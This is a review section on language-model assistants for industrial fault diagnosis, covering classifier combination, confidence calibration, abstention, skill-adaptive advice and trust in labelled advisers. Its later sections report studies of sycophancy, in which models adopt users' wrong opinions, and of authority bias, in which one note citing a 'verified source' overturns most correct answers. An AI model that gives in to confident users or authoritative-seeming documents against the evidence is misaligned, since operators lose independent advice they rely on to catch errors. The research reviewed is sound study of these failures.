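In an alarm flood, operators may have to act on whatever answer the tool displays, so how the tool produced that answer matters. A language-model assistant can merge several sources into one answer, show a confidence score, give no answer, or change its answer when the operator objects, and each of these affects how well people can judge the advice.

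### When a language model overrules the classifier

Many industrial assistants put a language model between a diagnostic classifier and the operator. Kim tested how well seven language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, used a classifier's diagnosis. The test used 150 runs of the Tennessee Eastman Process, covering five faults and normal operation. Each model diagnosed each run three times from a numerical summary of the plant's measurements. The second diagnosis repeated the first to measure how much the model's answers varied by chance. For the third, the prompt also included one sentence giving the classifier's diagnosis.

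| Source of the diagnosis | Right |
|---|---|
| Language models alone (average) | 64.67% |
| Language models shown the classifier's diagnosis | 77.43% |
| Classifier alone | 83.33% |
| Perfect selector | 92.76% |

The perfect selector is a hypothetical method that picks the right diagnosis whenever the language model or the classifier gives it. Its score shows that the language models correctly diagnosed some faults that the classifier missed, so a good combination could have beaten both. The actual combination was 5.9 points worse than the classifier alone (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0).

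The seven language models made 1,050 diagnoses across 150 runs. In 394 of these, either the classifier or the language model's initial diagnosis was right, but not both. The classifier was right in 295 of the 394, and the language models kept a wrong diagnosis in 140 of those (47.5%), which Kim calls missed corrections. In the other 99, the language model was right at first but ended up wrong in 15 (15.2%), which Kim calls harmful acceptances.

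One missed correction involved the two faults that Ung used to test students. The plant had a shift in the ratio between gases A and C, which the classifier identified. Qwen 3.8 had diagnosed a loss of gas A and kept that diagnosis after receiving the classifier's. An operator who saw only Qwen's final answer would have missed the correct diagnosis.

The merged answer also hides when the two sources disagree. Both were right in 580 of the 656 diagnoses where they were either both right or both wrong, so when they gave the same diagnosis, it was right at least 88% of the time. When they gave different ones, the classifier was right at most 75% of the time. An operator who saw both answers would know which diagnoses most needed checking, although with these models that would have been more than a third of them.

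The models also erred in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 5 accepted 97% of the classifier's corrections but kept only 3 of its 12 right answers when the classifier was wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 kept all 15 of its right answers but accepted none of the 15 corrections. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an operator's experience with one assistant may be a poor guide to another, even if both use the same classifier.

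Kim tried to fix the problem by changing the prompt. Telling the model to weigh both sources, without automatically deferring to either, cut harmful acceptances from 15 to 6 but raised missed corrections from 140 to 161. When the prompt also included the model's first diagnosis, harmful acceptances fell to zero, but missed corrections rose to 215 and accuracy fell to 72.2%. People who commit to an answer before seeing advice can similarly cling to it.

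The size of the loss probably depends on Kim's set-up. The prompt described the classifier's diagnosis as a prior and not as physical evidence, which may have led the models to discount it. Kim also chose a classifier that disagreed with the models often enough to study, and another plant's classifier might leave less to gain. Better evidence helped in one test on bearing vibration, where models given the frequencies at which each part of a bearing would show damage abandoned a correct diagnosis after wrong advice about 25 percentage points less often on average. It is therefore useful for a plant to compare a new assistant with the classifier underneath it, since comparing it only with the unaided language model would have made this combination look like a success.

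### What 80% should mean

A tool's confidence figures are calibrated if, for example, advice marked 80% is right 80% of the time. A plant can test this by collecting the diagnoses marked at about 80% and counting how many the repair crews confirmed.

A calibrated confidence figure helps a technician decide which diagnoses to check only if it varies between diagnoses. A tool that is right 85% of the time and puts "85%" beside every diagnosis is perfectly calibrated, but its figure gives no reason to check one diagnosis rather than another. Suppose the tool instead marks about two-thirds of its diagnoses 98% and the rest 60%, and both figures are accurate. It is still right 85% of the time overall. If a wrong diagnosis wastes eight hours and a novice's checks correct half of the tool's mistakes, it is worth spending at most about 5 minutes checking a diagnosis marked 98% and 96 minutes checking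 one marked 60%.

A badly calibrated confidence figure can be as informative as a well-calibrated one to someone who knows how to read it. *Learning to Trust* (2026) describes an experiment in which one version of a simulated AI was more likely to be right when it reported low confidence. An ideal observer who had learned this pattern could have told its right answers from its wrong ones 97% of the time. Technicians could learn such a pattern only if someone told them what the crews found, and the pattern could change when the plant bought new motors.

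Experts should get more from a calibrated figure than novices because they can combine it with their own knowledge. For example, the technician who remembers the motor change has a clue that is 12 times as common with other faults as with bearing faults. If the tool gives "bearing fault" a probability of 60%, the clue reduces it to about 11%, but if the tool gives it 98%, the clue reduces it only to about 80%. A novice who doesn't know what the motor change means can use the figure only to decide whether to check or call someone. That is still valuable, but the figure has to reflect the tool's uncertainty about unfamiliar faults. Percentages that must add up to 100 across a fixed list, like those on Ung's screens, leave no room for a fault that isn't on the list.

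People respond inconsistently to displayed confidence figures. In breast cancer care, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) found that low displayed confidence reduced trust in the AI and agreement with it, and made diagnoses take longer, as a designer would want. But in a question-answering task, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that displayed confidence only weakly predicted whether people switched to the AI's answer, and that its effect depended on the quality of the explanation. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) cites earlier work in which confidence figures helped people adjust their trust but did not, on their own, improve the decisions people made with the AI.

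Users' confidence in their own judgment also makes them less likely to follow the AI's advice. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) learned that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet they were right only 49.8% of the time after seeing its answers. Each extra point of confidence in their own first answer lowered the odds that they would adopt a conflicting recommendation by about 42%. An overconfident technician may therefore ignore an AI's well-calibrated confidence estimate of 95%. These experiments don't show whether novices and experts interpret the same estimate differently.

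### Tools that sometimes give no advice

A tool can abstain, giving no advice when its diagnosis is doubtful, instead of showing the diagnosis with a low figure. Suppose the two-band tool above abstains on every diagnosis it would have marked 60%, and the user follows the rest. A novice who is right half the time alone would then be right in 81.6% of cases, compared with 85% from copying every diagnosis. An expert who is right 90% of the time alone, even on the faults where the tool abstains, would reach 95.3%. Real experts would probably do worse than usual on the faults that confuse the tool, so their gain would be smaller.

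Abstention also affects how people treat the advice they receive. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports an experiment with 455 people recruited online, who made eight personal-finance decisions. For each decision, they chose an option, saw the AI's response and could then change their choice. One group received advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would advise only when its input seemed beneficial, and the AI displayed "No advice available" on two decisions between the third and the sixth. The researchers picked those two at random, so the abstentions were unrelated to difficulty. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, which the researchers used to measure acceptance.

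| Participants | Accepted advice, AI always advised | Accepted advice, AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Saw themselves as expert (115) | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Did not (340) | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The "experts" were the quarter of participants who rated their financial skills highest. The effect of abstention differed significantly between them and the other participants, but the small fall among the others was not significant on its own. The difference between groups disappeared when the researchers measured skill by the accuracy of people's first answers instead of their self-ratings.

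Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often self-rated experts accepted advice when their first answer was wrong. Those who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later, while those whose AI sometimes abstained went from 60.6% to 67.2%. The researchers attribute the decline to the effort of repeatedly weighing advice against one's own opinion, and the self-rated experts reported about 20% less mental burden when the AI abstained. But by the researchers' own estimate, the lower burden explains only 2.3 points of the 15-point gain.

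Another possible explanation is that experts in the comparison group tired of pointless suggestions. Their AI recommended a second good option on the decisions where the other AI abstained, even to people who had already chosen a good one. The number of disagreements these experts had experienced did not predict whether they later accepted advice, but the group included only about half of the 115 experts, so the study could have missed a modest effect. The result is stronger evidence for removing advice that adds nothing than for removing advice in general.

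The AI's advice was always sound, so the experiment can't show whether abstention helps people reject wrong diagnoses. A fifteen-minute task about credit cards and pensions is also very different from work in a control room. In a plant, a tool would abstain on the faults that were hardest for it to diagnose, which are the ones a trainee most needs help with. For the misaligned pump, a message such as "No diagnosis: bearing and coupling both possible, compare the spectrum" would give a novice a next step that "No advice available" doesn't.

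### Adapting to the operator's skill

If abstention helps confident users and slightly hurts others, a designer might want the tool to treat them differently, but it would first have to tell the two groups apart. A login can supply a job title and years of service, but years of service and self-described experience are both poor measures of skill. Interaction logs contain more information, such as which readings an operator opened, how long a check took and which diagnoses they overrode. The best evidence would be a record of each operator's own first diagnoses alongside what the crew found when they opened the machine.

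Such a record grows slowly, and ten confirmed diagnoses could take months to collect. Suppose a tool classes a technician as expert if at least 8 of their last 10 diagnoses were right. A technician who is right 90% of the time would fail this test about 7% of the time, and one who is right 60% of the time would pass it about 17% of the time. Skill with bearings is also a poor guide to skill with valves.

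In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) predicted how individuals would perform in a simulated control room. They recorded 47 chemical engineering students dealing with alarms in the simulated formaldehyde plant and fitted a hidden Markov model, which infers a few unobserved states from recorded data. The data were process measurements, alarms and actions such as opening a procedure or switching to manual control. One of the model's three states corresponded to participants who went on to fail, for instance by letting the reactor overheat. In the alarm-overflow scenario, the model predicted failure with 95.8% accuracy, often well in advance.

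Abbas and colleagues chose which state meant failure by comparing the states with the known outcomes, and they describe no test on people whose data the model had not already seen. They also don't report how often predicting success every time would have been right. Because the data include the state of the plant, the model may partly be detecting that the reactor is getting hotter. Its prediction that an operator will fail in an emergency could justify calling a supervisor, but it doesn't show whether the operator lacks knowledge or has too much to do. A tool that mistook an overloaded veteran for a novice might add explanations to the screen when the veteran has little time to read them.

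Abbas and colleagues suggest using the predictions to alert operators or supervisors, or to ask the operator's permission to automate a recovery. Their results also point to a possible drawback of more help. The students with AI support acted faster and reported less workload, but they had lower situation awareness in the analysis. The opposite is stated in the paper's conclusion.

Fuller guidance can help novices because it supplies what an expert already knows, such as the order in which to check possible causes and what each reading means. The same text would slow an expert down. But a tool that shortens its advice for anyone labelled an expert would harm the veteran who can't read a spectrum, because it would drop the explanation of the peak at twice the rotation speed. A tool that simplifies its advice for anyone labelled a novice might hide the spectrum from the recent graduate, the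 one person able to use it, who would then lose both the chance to catch the mistake and the practice.

Treating an expert as a novice wastes time and may lead them to stop reading, while treating a novice as an expert can leave a wrong diagnosis unchecked. If the user's expertise is unclear and there is time to read, the tool should therefore give the fuller guidance. Designers can limit both risks by adapting the order and length of the advice while keeping the same evidence available to everyone.

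Another option is to let users choose how much help they get. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2019), 30 certified screeners and 31 students looked for knives and guns in X-ray images. Half of the participants could choose between no aid, a cue that a target might be present, and a cue that also marked its position. The certified screeners were better and more self-confident, so their confidence would have been a reasonable basis for choosing. But screeners have to pass tests to be certified, while the confident technician at the pump would probably choose the least help, whether or not it was enough.

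### When the operator tells the assistant the answer

Operators often include their own theory when they talk to a language model, and models tend to shift their answers towards it regardless of the facts. Researchers call this sycophancy. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), models agreed with users' wrong opinions 63.7% of the time on average.

Evidence is mixed on whether models defer more to users who claim to be experts, but two studies found little effect. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, describing the user as a beginner, intermediate or advanced changed no model's rate of agreement by more than 4.4%. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) put about 42,000 factual questions to 14 models, with the user's opinion phrased in 21 ways. Claiming or denying expertise changed accuracy by no more than two percentage points. How sure the user sounded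 mattered more. The strongest wording presented a wrong opinion as shared ("We think the answer is X") and then asked what "we" think. It lowered accuracy to 28%, 29 points below the models' accuracy without any opinion.

Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, found the opposite about expertise. Their seven models answered a multiple-choice question, and then a simulated user suggested a different, wrong answer. The models switched more often when the user seemed more expert and when the suggestion was more plausible. On questions about medical diagnosis, they switched 31.3% of the time on average. They switched more often when their answers had varied across repeated attempts (39.6%) than when they had given the same answer every time (29.0%). *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) also reports that the user's role affects how often models give in on medical questions, and that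 they give in less often when the answer is grounded in reference material.

The results may conflict because the studies used different kinds of exchange. Seo and colleagues asked short factual questions in a single message, whereas the medical experiment made models defend a diagnosis against an objection. A technician arguing with an assistant about a pump is closer to the medical experiment, since several faults are plausible and the model may well be uncertain. None of these studies tested industrial diagnosis with real technicians, so it is still unknown how much a job title sways an assistant in a plant.

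When an assistant adapts to the user, operators can mistake their own opinion for independent support. If a confident technician types "I'm sure it's a loose mounting, do you agree?" and the assistant says yes, others on the shift may find the diagnosis harder to question because it seems to come from two sources. Operators who sound unsure get less false agreement, though their doubts may be better founded.

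This also affects the practice of having operators record a diagnosis before seeing the tool's. If the software passes the operator's diagnosis to the language model, the tool's answer is no longer independent, and comparing the two is nearly useless. The tool should produce its diagnosis before it receives the operator's. Operators should still be able to add information the sensors don't capture, such as a grinding noise or a recent motor change. A designer could provide one box for what the operator observed and another, which the model doesn't receive, for what they think it means.

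Documents can sway a model even more than a user can. In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar (2026) found that one note attributing a wrong answer to a verified source overturned between 45% and 88% of right answers in seven of eight models. The more authoritative the note sounded, the more often the models followed it. By altering the models' internal activity, Kumar could reduce deference to sources without equally reducing agreement with users, so training a model to stand up to users may not make it sceptical of documents. In a plant, an old work order that wrongly blames the bearing could have the same effect if the software presents it as a verified record. The models in Kim's study, by contrast, mostly gave too little weight to a classifier's diagnosis that the prompt described as a mere prior. Together, the two studies suggest that a few words in a prompt, which operators never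 see, can determine whether an assistant gives a source too much weight or too little.

### Whose advice it appears to be

The label on advice also affects how much people trust it. In *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022) ran three experiments in which participants received recommendations labelled as coming from an AI, a decision support system or a human expert. In one experiment, 274 people judged how reactive the contents of containers were in a simulated chemical plant. The average trust rating was 78.8 for the human expert, 66.8 for the AI and 67.1 for the decision support system. Half of the participants saw one obviously wrong recommendation, which lowered trust whatever the label. On average, participants estimated that the adviser was right 75% of the time, when it had been right at least 90%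 of the time.

The human adviser in that experiment was an expert, so people may have trusted the expertise rather than the human. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2024) tested this by adding a human novice as an adviser in an online task with simulated X-rays. People trusted the human expert most, then the AI, then the human novice. Trust fell after mistakes and recovered when the advice was right again, and people were no more forgiving of one kind of adviser than another.

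Both studies varied the adviser's supposed expertise but not the participants' own, so they can't show whether veterans and trainees would respond differently to the same label. The label could matter more to trainees, who have less experience to rely on. Operators would probably accept a message marked "verified by plant experts" more often than the same message marked "AI", whether it was right or wrong, which is a reason to reserve the expert label for diagnoses that a named person has checked.

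Participants in the chemical-plant experiment also rated the human expert as more responsible for the advice than the AI (4.4 against 2.8). This may help explain why the veterans at the Indian technology company felt more accountable when they accepted a tool's suggestion. Technicians can share the blame for a wrong diagnosis with the colleague who suggested it, but may expect to bear it alone if the suggestion came from an AI.
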